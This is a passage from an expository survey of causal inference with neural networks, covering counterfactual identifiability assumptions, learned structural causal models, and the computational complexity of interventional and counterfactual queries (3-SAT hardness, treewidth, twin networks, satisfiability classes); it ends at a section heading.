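Diagrams can come from expert knowledge. A doctor may know that prescriptions depend on blood pressure, or that a treatment came before an outcome. Padh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, object that experts hesitate to rule out a dependence with certainty and often disagree. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram whose arrows never form a loop.) The method needs dependences to be ruled out, because each missing arrow is an assumption that a dependence is absent. An unnecessary arrow may widen the bounds, but it does not make them wrong.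 For instance, adding a two-headed arrow to model A's diagram replaces the answer 0.8 with the range from 0.4 to 0.9.

Researchers can also infer the causal diagram from the data. Discovery algorithms look for patterns, such as two variables becoming unrelated once a third is held fixed, and discard diagrams that would not produce them. Xia and colleagues mention this as an option when the diagram is unknown. But Padh and colleagues point out that these algorithms often rely on untestable assumptions themselves or return a class of diagrams that fit equally well. The results can also change with the algorithm's settings.

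Several methods therefore work with more than one diagram. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) derives bounds that hold for every diagram in a class that the data cannot narrow further. *Causal Effect Identification in Uncertain Causal Networks* (2022) gives each arrow a probability and looks for the formula most likely to be valid. Padh and colleagues find bounds over all the diagrams compatible with partial knowledge, even when there are too many to check one by one, using the same kind of training as neural networks. In their tests on simulated and real data, the bounds usually contained the true effect without being needlessly wide.

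Some mistakes in a diagram are also harmless. In an example from *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, the bounds are 0.283 and 0.615 whether or not the instrument and the treatment share a hidden cause, so an investigator would not need to find out whether they do.

When a hidden confounder cannot be ruled out, sensitivity analysis can show how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the table for models A and B, Y is 1 in 80 per cent of cases with X = 1 and in 20 per cent of cases with X = 0. Without confounding, an intervention setting X to 1 in the X = 0 group would give a rate of 80 per cent, and one setting X to 0 in the X = 1 group would give 20 per cent. The effect of X would then be 0.6. If confounding could shift each of these two unseen rates by up to s, the effect would be at least 0.6 − s, so X raises Y unless the shift can reach 0.6, which is its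 exact size in model B. A doctor who cannot rule out a hidden confounder may still be able to say that one this strong is implausible. Tan and colleagues cite a neural framework for such analyses by Frauen and colleagues, but the limit on the confounder's strength still has to come from outside the records.

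## What must be assumed before a network can answer a counterfactual question?

Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose that in a very large trial, half the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. Two different worlds would produce this result. In the first, the drug affects nobody, because half the patients would recover with or without it and the rest would not recover in either case. In the second, the drug reverses every patient's outcome, so half recover only with it and half only without it. For a treated patient who recovered, the probability that the drug was needed is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

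Both worlds fit a diagram with one arrow from the drug to recovery and no hidden confounder. They also have the same answer to every interventional question, so repeating the trial would not help distinguish them.

Other recovery rates narrow the answer. If 90 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 30 per cent recover without it, at least 60 per cent would recover only with the drug. The share cannot exceed 70 per cent, because the other 30 per cent recover without it. Therefore, between 67 and 78 per cent of the treated patients who recovered needed the drug.

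The same problem arises when outcomes are continuous. Suppose the background variable U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In two possible models, the outcome under the first action is U. The outcome under the second action is U in one model and 1 − U in the other. Both models spread the outcomes under each action evenly between 0 and 1, so no experiment can tell them apart. But if the first action produced 0.9, the second would have produced 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other. Abduction recovers U exactly, since an outcome of 0.9 under the first action means U is 0.9, but experiments can't determine how the outcome under the second action depends on U.

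### A diagram and some experiments

One way to answer counterfactual questions is to combine experiments with a causal diagram, whose missing arrows constrain counterfactuals as well as interventions. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2023) illustrates this with a casino that has three slot machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each day one machine pays out 60 per cent of the time, one 40 per cent and one 20 per cent. A data scientist suspects that the casino predicts each customer's choice from their mood and gives the predicted machine the 40 per cent rate. The next machine in numerical order, with 0 following 2, would get 60 per cent and the previous one 20 per cent.

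If this is right, customers win 40 per cent of the time on the machine they choose. They would win equally often on a machine assigned at random, since 40 per cent is the average of the three rates. Observation and experiment give the same result, as they would if the choice and the payout had no common cause. But a customer who chose machine 2 would have had a 60 per cent chance of winning on machine 0.

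Suppose the only arrow in the true diagram runs from the choice of machine to winning. A customer's choice would then be unrelated to how they would have done on another machine, and the chance of winning on machine 0 would be 40 per cent for everyone. The data scientist's model therefore satisfies every interventional constraint of the true diagram but violates a counterfactual one. An ordinary randomised trial would not detect this error, but one that also recorded each customer's intended choice would.

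Xia and colleagues prove that neural causal models built from a diagram satisfy all of its counterfactual constraints and can represent every structural causal model with that diagram, provided the variables take finitely many values. The equivalence theorem for interventions therefore extends to counterfactuals. So does the test with two copies, though both copies must now fit every available dataset, observational or experimental. Given unlimited data and perfect training, the test is sound and complete, meaning that it always determines correctly whether a question is identifiable. For the half-and-half trial, it would report failure, because one copy would give the answer 0 and the other 1.

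To carry out abduction in a trained model, one draws many sets of random numbers, runs the networks on each, and throws away the draws that do not reproduce the observed facts. The remaining draws go through the usual action and prediction steps.

In the hospital example, records and a trial together show how many of the treated patients would have survived without the drug. A trial would show that 40 per cent of patients survive if nobody gets the drug. The records show that 22.7 per cent of all patients went untreated and survived. The other 17.3 percentage points must come from the 29 per cent of patients whose doctors prescribed the drug, so about 60 per cent of those patients would have survived without it. With the drug, 74 per cent of them survived. Statisticians call this difference of about 14 percentage points the effect of treatment on the treated. The doctors' prescriptions therefore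 helped the patients who got them, on average, although giving the drug to everyone would increase deaths.

Whether a particular survivor needed the drug is still not identifiable. Without the hypertension data, the records and the trial together imply that between 20 and 54 per cent of treated survivors would have died untreated. In the invented model, the figure is 30 per cent.

Xia and colleagues tested their method on 32 cases, covering every combination of four diagrams, four questions and two sets of data (records alone, or records plus an experiment on the treatment). The questions were the average effect, the effect on the treated, and two that separate a treatment's direct effect from the part that passes through another variable. They trained some models to maximise the probability of the data, as in the earlier work on interventions, and others as generative adversarial networks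 (GANs), in which a second network tries to distinguish the model's output from real data.

The GAN version classified the questions more accurately on average. The version that maximised probability did slightly better on identifiable questions but much worse on the others. Mistaking an unidentifiable question for an identifiable one is the more dangerous error, because the investigator then receives a number that the data do not support. When one of the recorded variables had 16 components instead of one, only the GAN version worked, and its error on identifiable questions fell below 0.05 once it had enough records. As in the earlier tests, the researchers supplied the correct diagrams.

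### Restricting the functions

The diagram for the half-and-half trial does not rule out a world in which the drug reverses every outcome. Ruling it out requires an assumption about the functions themselves. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the drug never harms anyone. Under this assumption, the chance that a treated patient who recovered needed the drug is 0 in the half-and-half trial and 67 per cent in the trial with recovery rates of 90 and 30 per cent.

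In both trials, assuming monotonicity leaves only the lowest answer in the range. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) proves a similar result for longer chains of yes-or-no variables, where an investigator knows everything that happened in a case and asks how far an exposure was responsible. If no variable in the chain lowers the next one, the range shrinks to the answer that assigns the least responsibility to the exposure.

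For continuous outcomes, a strong assumption is additive noise, Y = g(X) + U, in which the treatment shifts everyone by the same amount. If a drug lowers average blood pressure by ten points, each treated patient's pressure would have been ten points higher without it. A weaker assumption is that the outcome rises with U under every treatment. The treatment may then affect people by different amounts, but it never changes their order. Write F_x(y) for the share of people whose outcome under treatment x is at most y. If the treatment is unrelated to U, someone who had outcome y under x would have had this outcome under x′:

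y′ = F_x′⁻¹(F_x(y))

Under this rule, a patient at the 90th percentile of the treated group would have been at the 90th percentile of the untreated group. The rule gives 0.9 in the example with U and 1 − U.

*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies a wider class of mechanisms that includes additive noise as a special case. A mechanism is bijective if, for any fixed values of the direct causes, each value of U produces a different outcome and every possible outcome comes from some value of U. Abduction is then exact, because one can run the mechanism backwards to recover U. One can then run it forwards again with the new treatment.

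U and 1 − U are both monotone bijections, but the first increases with U and the second decreases. Assuming bijectivity is therefore not enough to exclude the unwanted case. One also has to assume that the direction is the same under every treatment.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that bijective mechanisms give identifiable counterfactuals in three causal structures, each with its own requirements.

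- **No hidden confounder.** The treatment must be unrelated to U. The outcome must be a single number that rises with U under every treatment, or falls with U under every treatment.
- **An instrument.** The treatment and the outcome may share a hidden cause. The treatment has finitely many values, and the instrument needs at least as many. At every level of U, each treatment must be possible and the instrument must have a strong influence on which one occurs. The outcome must again be a single number with a consistent direction, and the functions must be smooth.
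- **A back-door variable.** Some recorded variable Z must account for all of the dependence between the treatment and U. The outcome may have several components, and it need not be monotone. However, the treatment must vary continuously, the functions must be smooth, and Z must shift the distribution of U in enough different ways. An outcome with d components requires at least d + 1 values of Z.

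A simpler case shows how Z lets the last structure do without monotonicity. Suppose young patients tend to have high values of U, old patients low ones, and age affects the outcome only through U. If the outcome is U under both actions, the young will tend to have higher outcomes under both. If the outcome is U under the first action but 1 − U under the second, the young will tend to have lower outcomes under the second. Comparing the age groups therefore distinguishes two models that look identical in the population as a whole.

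In one experiment, the task was to draw an entire ellipse from a single point on it. The background variables were the ellipse's two dimensions, the treatment was the point's angle, and the outcome was the point's coordinates. With a suitable back-door variable, the method's average error was 1 per cent. Two networks that ignored the causal structure had errors of 607 and 582 per cent, even though one received the same back-door variable as input.

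In a second experiment, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues studied video streaming, where services want to know how fast a past download would have been at a different picture quality. The background variable was the capacity of the network link. More capacity always means a faster download, so monotonicity had a physical justification. They used a simulator that could produce the true counterfactual, and compared their error with that of a standard method that wrongly assumes quality does not affect speed. Their error was 4 per cent of the standard method's when the service sometimes chose the quality at random, 10 per cent with either an instrument or a back-door variable, and 6 per cent with both.

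### Learned models that fit equally well

The problem is worse for images and other complex outcomes because they need more than one background variable. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) shows that networks that learn each function of a structural causal model from observations can still get counterfactuals wrong, even with a known causal diagram, no hidden confounders and unlimited data.

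Their argument uses the fact that such networks usually start from several independent random numbers that follow the same bell curve. In two dimensions, these form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the cloud whenever the treatment is 0, then applying the true function, gives a second function that generates exactly the same data. Suppose the outcome is (U₁, U₂) when the treatment is 1, and someone with treatment 0 had the outcome (2, 0). If the true function ignores the treatment, that person's outcome under treatment 1 would have been (2, 0). The second function, with a counterclockwise quarter turn, gives (0, −2) instead. The argument does not require the functions to be bijective, and it fails only if rotating the cloud does not change the outcome.

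Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also propose a way to measure how uncertain a model's counterfactuals are. They train a second model to fit the data equally well while disagreeing as much as possible with the first model's counterfactuals. In their identifiable test case, which concerned the thickness and brightness of handwritten digits, the second model's fit worsened as soon as they pushed its counterfactuals away from the first model's. In a case with a two-dimensional outcome, the fit stayed good until the mean squared disagreement reached about 1, which on their scale is roughly the error from always answering that the treatment would have made no difference. A large disagreement between models that fit equally well proves that the fit doesn't determine the counterfactual answer, but a small one is weaker evidence that it does, since training may have failed to find the model that disagrees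 most.

### When do two models agree on every counterfactual?

Two models can have different background variables and still agree on all counterfactuals. If the outcome is U under both actions in one model and 1 − U under both in another, the models differ only in how they label people. Someone labeled 0.9 in the first model is labeled 0.1 in the second, and both models predict an outcome of 0.9 for that person under either action. The problem in the original example comes from switching labels between actions.

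Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, turn this idea into a general definition. Two structural causal models whose variables can be put in the same causal order are exogenously isomorphic if one can translate each background variable of the first into the corresponding one of the second, one to one, so that two conditions hold. The translation must turn the first model's distribution of background variables into the second's. And for each variable i, every setting v of the other variables and almost every value u, the functions must satisfy

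f_i⁽²⁾(v, h_i(u)) = f_i⁽¹⁾(v, u)

where h_i is the translation. The important detail is that h_i does not depend on v. In the example with U and 1 − U, the translation would have to leave U alone under one action and reverse it under the other, so the models are not isomorphic.

Chen and Du prove that isomorphic models agree on every counterfactual question. Each setting of the first model's background variables has a counterpart in the second. Under any intervention, corresponding settings give the first variable in the causal order the same value in both models, so the second variable also has the same value, and so on. The observed facts rule out corresponding settings in the two models, and each remaining setting has the same probability as its counterpart. The models therefore give the same result at each step of abduction, action and prediction. An investigator can recover a consistent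 relabelling of the background variables instead of the true ones.

They then give assumptions that guarantee such a relabelling. There must be no hidden confounders, and the investigator must know the causal order and the distribution of the observed data. The functions must also be triangular and monotone. In a triangular function, the components of an outcome come in a fixed order, and each depends on its own background variable and the earlier ones. The function is monotone if each component always rises, or always falls, as its own background variable increases. Many normalising flows, which are networks built from reversible steps, have this form.

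In tests on 50 random models, the most accurate of four network designs had a counterfactual error of 0.37. Removing the triangular form raised it to 0.64. Reversing the causal order or making the background variables depend on one another also raised errors on average, though the amounts varied greatly from model to model.

The order of the components in a triangular model is an assumption that can change its counterfactual predictions. Suppose a treatment affects two measurements, each of which follows a standard bell curve with or without treatment. The measurements are unrelated in untreated patients and have a correlation of 0.6 in treated patients. An untreated patient scored 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Three models reproduce both groups' distributions exactly but predict different scores for this patient under treatment. A triangular model that starts with the first measurement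 predicts 1 and 0.6, while one that starts with the second predicts 0.8 and 0. Optimal transport, another common choice, converts one distribution into the other with the smallest total squared change, and it predicts about 0.95 and 0.32.

### Beyond monotone functions

Some physical systems violate monotonicity. For example, the same small disturbance may push an object left or right, depending on where a robot is touching it. *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) therefore allows the direction of the effect to change with the circumstances. It keeps the causal order and requires each function to be reversible when its direct causes are fixed. It also requires that the translation between the model and any other that fits the same data not depend on the circumstances.

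They show with an example that the first two conditions are not enough. In one model Y = U, and in the other Y is U when X is positive and −U when X is negative. If U follows a bell curve centred on zero, both models produce the same distribution of data. For a case with X = 1 and Y = 2, changing X to −1 gives Y = 2 in the first model and Y = −2 in the second.

Tan and colleagues prove that, for reversible models with the same order and the same data, the third condition is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism. This identifies exactly what monotonicity had been contributing, but not how to establish the condition. It is always possible to reverse the ranks of a continuous background variable in some circumstances without changing the data, so the condition can hold only if something else has already excluded the rival models this produces.

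Their network includes a switch that sets the direction in each set of circumstances. On simulated data with abrupt changes of direction, its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotone model. Where the noise is symmetrical, as in the example above, data alone could not reveal the direction, so any success there must depend on assumptions built into the network's design.

In a simulated door-opening task, models had to predict whether the door would have opened if the robot had acted differently. Over three training runs, the network was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a flow model and 55 per cent for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But the flow model predicted the door's angle more accurately. In a pushing task where changes of direction mattered less, the network was right in 18 of 32 cases and a simple linear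 model in 24.

### Which of these assumptions can data test?

An experimenter can make the treatment unrelated to the background variables by assigning it at random. Assumptions about the functions are harder to secure.

Data can refute monotonicity for a yes-or-no outcome. In the hospital example, fewer patients survive when everyone takes the drug than when nobody does, so the drug must harm someone. The trial's totals are still consistent with the opposite assumption, that the drug never helps anyone, which is false because it would save 7.5 per cent of patients. Separating the results by hypertension would expose the error, because the drug raises survival among hypertensive patients from 70 to 100 per cent. But even if survival rose in no recorded group, the drug might still help some patients who have no recorded trait in common.

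For a single continuous outcome, the distributions in a trial's two groups cannot even refute the assumption that people keep the same rank with or without treatment, because some rank-preserving rule always converts one distribution into the other. Additive noise is easier to refute because it requires the outcomes in both groups to have the same spread and shape. A match would not confirm it, though. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, then U and 1 − U have the same distribution, but the change from U to 1 − U differs from person to person.

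*Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (2026) examines how differences between groups defined by a recorded trait, such as age, can identify or test a counterfactual rule. If age affects the outcome only through U, the same rule must work for the young and the old. In the earlier example, where the outcome under the second action is 1 − U, the rank-preserving rule would predict high outcomes for the young under that action, but the data would show low ones. The test is valid only if the assumption about age holds.

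The remaining assumptions have to come from knowledge of the subject. For example, it may be obvious that more network capacity does not slow a download. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the example that exposure to a harmful agent should not make disease less likely, but cautions that such an assumption may not be appropriate in every context.

### Realistic images

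A network can produce a convincing counterfactual picture even if none of these assumptions is true. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (Sanchez and Tsaftaris, 2022) uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. Running this process backwards converts a photograph into noise, which serves as abduction. The model then removes the noise while a classifier steers the result towards a different label. Sanchez and Tsaftaris judged the pictures by how realistic they looked and how little had changed, and reported better results on both than earlier methods. They stated their assumptions, which include a known causal model and an identifiable intervention.

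A counterfactual can be realistic and still be wrong. In the example with U and 1 − U, both answers are ordinary outcomes that occur equally often. Choosing the answer that requires the least change is not reliable either. That rule would favour a world where the drug affects nobody over one where it reverses every outcome, although the trial supports both equally. In the diffusion model, the amount of change also depends on how strongly the classifier steers, which the researchers choose.

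Other checks have the same weakness. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues mention three that Monteiro and colleagues proposed for image counterfactuals. An intervention that changes nothing should return the original image, reversing an intervention should restore it, and the new image should show the feature that the intervention set. These checks can catch a faulty model, but U and 1 − U both pass, for instance because subtracting from 1 twice returns the original number.

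For some purposes, it may not matter which of the models that fit is used. A designer who wants varied, realistic training images can use any of them. But a doctor who asks how a particular patient's scan would have looked without a disease needs the right one, because two models that generate scans equally well may show different anatomy. Training a second model to disagree with the first can reveal how large that difference might be.

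## How much computation do causal answers take?

An answer can be identifiable and still take too long to compute. The hospital's model has four yes-or-no background variables, so answering a question about it only requires adding up the probabilities of sixteen kinds of patient. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles that number, and 100 variables would give about 10³⁰ kinds.

Whether a better method can avoid this depends on the task. One task is to compute a number, such as survival under do(X = 1), from a complete model. Another is to decide whether any model satisfies all the causal statements in a list, such as the results of a few trials. A third is training, which means finding a particular model that fits the data. A proof that one of these tasks is hard doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

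### A causal model that encodes a logic puzzle

Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2022) prove in *A Taxonomy for Inference in Causal Model Families* that computing exact probabilities in a neural causal model is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve NP-hard problems that quickly in every case.

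The proof turns a kind of logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a causal model. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which joins three letters or their negations with "or". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. A small example is:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (a or not b or not c)

In the corresponding causal model, a, b and c are separate fair coin tosses. Each clause is a variable that has three direct causes and equals 1 if the clause is true. Further variables combine the clauses with "and". The last of these variables, X, equals 1 only if every clause is true.

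The coins have eight equally likely outcomes. The first clause fails only if all three letters are false, the second only if a and b are true and c is false, and the third only if a is false and b and c are true. The remaining five outcomes make X equal 1, so P(X = 1) is 5/8. With n letters, this probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for computing exact probabilities in causal models would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and 3-SAT is NP-hard.

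Every function in the model is simple enough for a tiny network, and the difficulty comes from how the functions are connected. The question also does not involve an intervention, so the result is not specific to causation. Zečević and colleagues point out that it carries over from Bayesian networks, an older kind of graphical model, for which Gregory Cooper proved the same result in 1990. They still take it as a strong reason not to rely on neural causal models in practice. That goes too far, because the theorem is about exact answers in the worst case.

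### Simulation and rare evidence

An approximate answer often takes little computation. One can draw values for the background variables, compute the other variables in causal order, and repeat this many times to see how often the event occurs. After m runs, the typical error in estimating a probability p is √(p(1 − p)/m), regardless of how many variables the model has. For survival under do(X = 1) in the hospital example, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.4 percentage points. The intervention adds no computation, since it only replaces a function with a constant.

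Simulation does not solve 3-SAT because it cannot distinguish a tiny probability from zero. If a puzzle with 100 letters has a single solution, X will equal 1 about once in 10³⁰ runs. At a billion runs a second, the average wait would be nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. But people choosing a treatment seldom care whether a probability is 10⁻³⁰ or zero, so the theorem is not much of an obstacle to answering ordinary interventional questions.

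Counterfactual questions take more computation, because abduction by simulation discards every run that does not reproduce the observed facts. In the hospital example, 48 per cent of patients go untreated and die, so nearly half the runs are usable. The method needs more runs as more is known about a patient. If a patient's file contained 20 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each with an even chance, only about one run in a million would match it. With a continuous measurement, practically no run would match exactly. Bijective mechanisms avoid this problem because one can run them backwards.

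No approximation method can be fast in every case unless 3-SAT can be solved quickly. Suppose a method could always estimate P(a = 1 | X = 1) with an error of less than 0.5. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is above 0, so some solution has a true. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 1, so some solution has a false. Fixing a to that value and repeating the procedure for the other variables produces a solution if there is one. Even rough estimates are therefore NP-hard to compute when the evidence may be rare. The same is true for an observational question about a rare kind of patient.

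### Sum-product networks

Another approach is to choose a type of model that always gives exact answers quickly. A sum-product network combines probability distributions over single variables into a distribution over many variables, using only weighted sums and products. The parts of a sum must all cover the same variables, and the parts of a product must have no variables in common.

For example, this sum-product network represents the table that models A and B share:

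½ x₀ (0.8 y₀ + 0.2 y₁) + ½ x₁ (0.2 y₀ + 0.8 y₁)

To find the probability of a record, one sets x₀ to 1 if X = 0 and to 0 otherwise, and sets the other inputs the same way. To find P(Y = 1) regardless of X, one sets x₀, x₁ and y₁ to 1 and y₀ to 0, which gives 0.5. A single calculation therefore sums over all values of the ignored variables, in time proportional to the number of connections in the network.

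The expression is the same for both models, so it does not determine the effect of do(X = 1). A sum-product network can answer only observational questions unless someone supplies a causal diagram and derives a formula from it. Zečević and colleagues prove that the network can then evaluate the formula quickly, provided the formula does not have too many terms. Adjusting for 20 yes-or-no variables could require about a million terms.

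Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Interventional Sum-Product Networks*, had earlier tried to do without the formula. In their system, a neural network takes as input the causal diagram after an intervention, with the arrows into the chosen variable removed, and sets the weights of a sum-product network. Further questions about the same intervention then take linear time to answer, but a new intervention requires another pass through the neural network.

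They tested it on four datasets with four to eight variables, using a measure of error that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The average error was between 0.001 and 0.013, depending on the variable set, compared with 0.015 to 0.588 for two other kinds of network. But this approach needs data from interventions, which investigators often lack, so it is mainly a fast way to store and retrieve the effects of interventions that someone has already carried out. It also cannot answer counterfactual questions, because it has no background variables to carry over from the actual case to the imagined one.

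In the 2022 paper, Zečević and colleagues kept the full structural causal model and used a separate sum-product network for each variable's function. This model can represent all three levels, and the time to compute one function grows only linearly with its size. In most of their tests it was about as accurate as a neural causal model, but for one intervention its error was 0.310 and the neural causal model's was 0.026. The 3-SAT proof still applies, because making each function faster doesn't change the connections between them.

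### Treewidth

Some connections are much easier to deal with than others. In the chain A → B → C, one can find the probability of C by summing over A first, which leaves a small table for B, and then summing over B. There is no need to list every combination of all three. Treewidth measures how far this trick can go for a given diagram. To find it:

1. Connect any two variables that directly cause the same variable, and ignore the directions of the arrows.
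2. Remove the variables one at a time, connecting all the neighbours of each variable to one another as it goes.
3. Count each variable together with the neighbours it had when it was removed. The treewidth is the largest of these counts minus one, for the order of removal that makes it smallest.

Removing A, then B, then C gives counts of 2, 2 and 1, so the chain has a treewidth of 1. Removing B first gives a count of 3. If A also affects C directly, all three variables are connected from the start, so every order begins with a count of 3 and the treewidth is 2.

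Removing a variable requires building a table over that variable and its neighbours. If the treewidth is w and the variables are yes-or-no, the largest table has 2ʷ⁺¹ entries. Total time grows exponentially with the treewidth but linearly with the number of variables. A chain of 1,000 variables needs about 1,000 tables with four entries each.

A chain has the same treewidth however long it is, which casts doubt on an experiment by Zečević and colleagues. They lengthened a chain and found that the running time grew exponentially, both for neural causal models and for their own version, and they took this as confirmation of the 3-SAT theorem. The growth probably came from summing over every combination of values, which a chain does not require. Models built from 3-SAT puzzles are hard because the clauses can connect the letters in many overlapping ways, which makes the treewidth large.

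### Two worlds in one graph

A twin network turns a counterfactual question into an ordinary calculation on a larger graph. The graph has two copies of each variable, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world, except for the background variables, which both worlds share.

For the patient who died without the drug, we enter X = 0 and Y = 0 as observations in the actual copy. In the imagined copy, we cut the arrows into X, set X to 1 and find the probability that Y is 1. The observed death changes the probabilities of the shared background variables, which affect survival in the imagined copy. The result is 2.17 per cent, the same as from abduction, action and prediction.

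Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, prove that if a model's graph has treewidth w, its twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. They take the best order for removing variables from the original graph and adapt it to the twin network by removing each variable's copy immediately after the variable itself. Each group of variables that must share a table then contains at most the original group and its copies, so a group of w + 1 variables grows to at most 2w + 2.

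The largest table can therefore grow to the square of its former size. With a treewidth of 10 and yes-or-no variables, it grows from about 2,000 entries to at most 4 million, which a computer can handle easily. With a treewidth of 20, it grows from 2 million to as many as 4 trillion. In theory, a counterfactual question is tractable whenever observational and interventional questions about the same model are, but the larger table can still matter in practice.

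Han and colleagues generated random models with 50 to 300 variables, then added background variables. They used a standard heuristic to choose the order in which to eliminate variables, because finding the best order is NP-hard. The twin networks' widths were always less than twice those of the original graphs, and often much less. For questions that compare N worlds, they prove that the width is at most N(w + 1) − 1, where w is the original graph's width.

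These results require a complete model whose variables take finitely many values, which engineers sometimes have. Han and colleagues give the example of a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. One input is on and the other is off, but both outputs are off, so something is broken. An engineer wants to know whether the broken circuit would give the right outputs if both inputs were on. Engineers know what each gate should do and can estimate how often it fails, and whether a gate is working is a background variable shared by the actual and hypothetical worlds. Investigators studying a disease would first have to learn the model, and if the question is not identifiable, the twin network will compute the answer given by whichever model they happened to learn.

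### Making use of unknown functions

In a structural causal model, the value of each variable, other than the background variables, is determined by its direct causes and background variables. The usual methods based on treewidth can take advantage of this only when the functions that relate the variables are known. *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) describes a way to do so even when the functions are unknown.

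Any such function can be written as a table with a 1 for the value the variable takes and a 0 for every other value. Multiplying this table by itself leaves it unchanged, since 0 × 0 is 0 and 1 × 1 is 1, so a calculation can include several copies of it. Suppose a calculation involves three tables, one over X and Y, one over X and Z, and one over X and W. Summing over X would normally mean multiplying all three into a table over four variables. But if the first table is the function that determines X from Y, the calculation can multiply one copy of it by the second table and another copy by the third, then sum over X in each product separately. Neither product has more than three variables. For any given value of Y, only one value of X contributes, so multiplying the two sums gives the same result as the original sum.

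The extra copies can save an enormous amount of computation. One example is a model of a grid with one variable for each row, one for each column, and one for each cell, which depends on its row and column variables. All the row variables share one background variable, and all the column variables share another. For a 100 by 100 grid, the treewidth is 101, so the usual methods would need a table with more than 10³⁰ entries. With the extra copies, no table has to cover more than three variables.

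Darwiche uses this method to turn a causal diagram into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications with adjustable numbers in place of the unknown functions and probabilities. Once these numbers are fitted to the records, each question takes a single pass through the circuit. To compute the effect of setting X, one replaces all the numbers for X's function with 1 and enters the chosen value. Some of these circuits have tens of millions of parts and take milliseconds to evaluate.

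An investigator using the circuit still has to check separately that a question is identifiable, but does not need to derive a formula. Darwiche covered only observational and interventional questions, but Han and colleagues later showed that the bound of 2w + 1 also holds for the smaller treewidth that this method achieves.

### Does any model fit?

Now suppose we have no model, only a list of statements: 25 per cent of patients in a trial survive with the drug, 40 per cent survive without it, and the drug never harms anyone. No structural causal model satisfies this list, because a drug that harms nobody cannot lower survival. The satisfiability problem is the task of deciding whether any model satisfies a given list of statements.

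Many of the questions in earlier sections can be put in this form. A conclusion follows from a set of assumptions if no model satisfies both the assumptions and the conclusion's negation. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, 2023) shows how to do this check for front-door adjustment. Bounds can be checked in a similar way. Some model that fits the hospital's records without hypertension has 92 per cent of patients surviving under do(X = 1), but no such model has 93 per cent.

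The difficulty depends on whether the statements may multiply probabilities together and whether they may use the summation sign Σ. The sign matters because difficulty is measured relative to the length of the list, and a short sum over 20 yes-or-no variables stands for about a million terms. The table gives the complexity class for which each version of the problem is complete, meaning it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

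| Statements may use | Observational | Interventional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | NP | NP | NP |
| Addition and multiplication | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Addition and Σ | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Addition, multiplication and Σ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

- **∃ℝ** covers problems that amount to asking whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities.
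- **NP^PP** is like NP, but the computer checking a solution can also call on a device that tells it whether most settings of a formula's variables make it true.
- **PSPACE** covers problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **NEXP** covers problems for which a computer can check a solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long.
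- **succ-∃ℝ** is like ∃ℝ, but for exponentially large sets of equations that have a short description. It contains everything in NEXP.

*From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) proves the results in the third row. There the problem gets harder at each level, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that the three classes differ. At the observational level, a computer can guess a distribution with only a few possible outcomes, and then mainly has to count how many terms of each sum are true.

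Interventional statements can encode a game in which one player responds to another. Suppose a list of these statements requires X to differ from Y under both do(Y = 0) and do(Y = 1). A model can satisfy this by making X the opposite of Y, but only if Y comes before X in the causal order, because otherwise X cannot depend on Y. Longer lists can describe games with many moves. A computer can check them one intervention at a time, reusing the same memory, because each probability in a list involves only one intervention.

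Counterfactual statements compare what would happen in the same case under different interventions, so the computer can no longer discard one response before processing the next. It may have to write out the whole model, which can be exponentially larger than the list.

This explains why Han and colleagues found that counterfactuals are not much harder than other questions, while Dörfler and colleagues found that they can be. If the model is given, the input already contains all the responses, and a second copy of the graph is enough to compare them. If the model is unknown, the computer has to find a set of responses that is consistent across all the interventions at once. Even then, counterfactuals are harder only in the third row. In the full language of the last row, observational questions are already as hard as counterfactual ones. A few trial results, written out term by term without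 multiplication, belong in the first row, where the problem is still NP-complete, but solvers can often handle such problems in practice.

### Does a diagram make the search easier?

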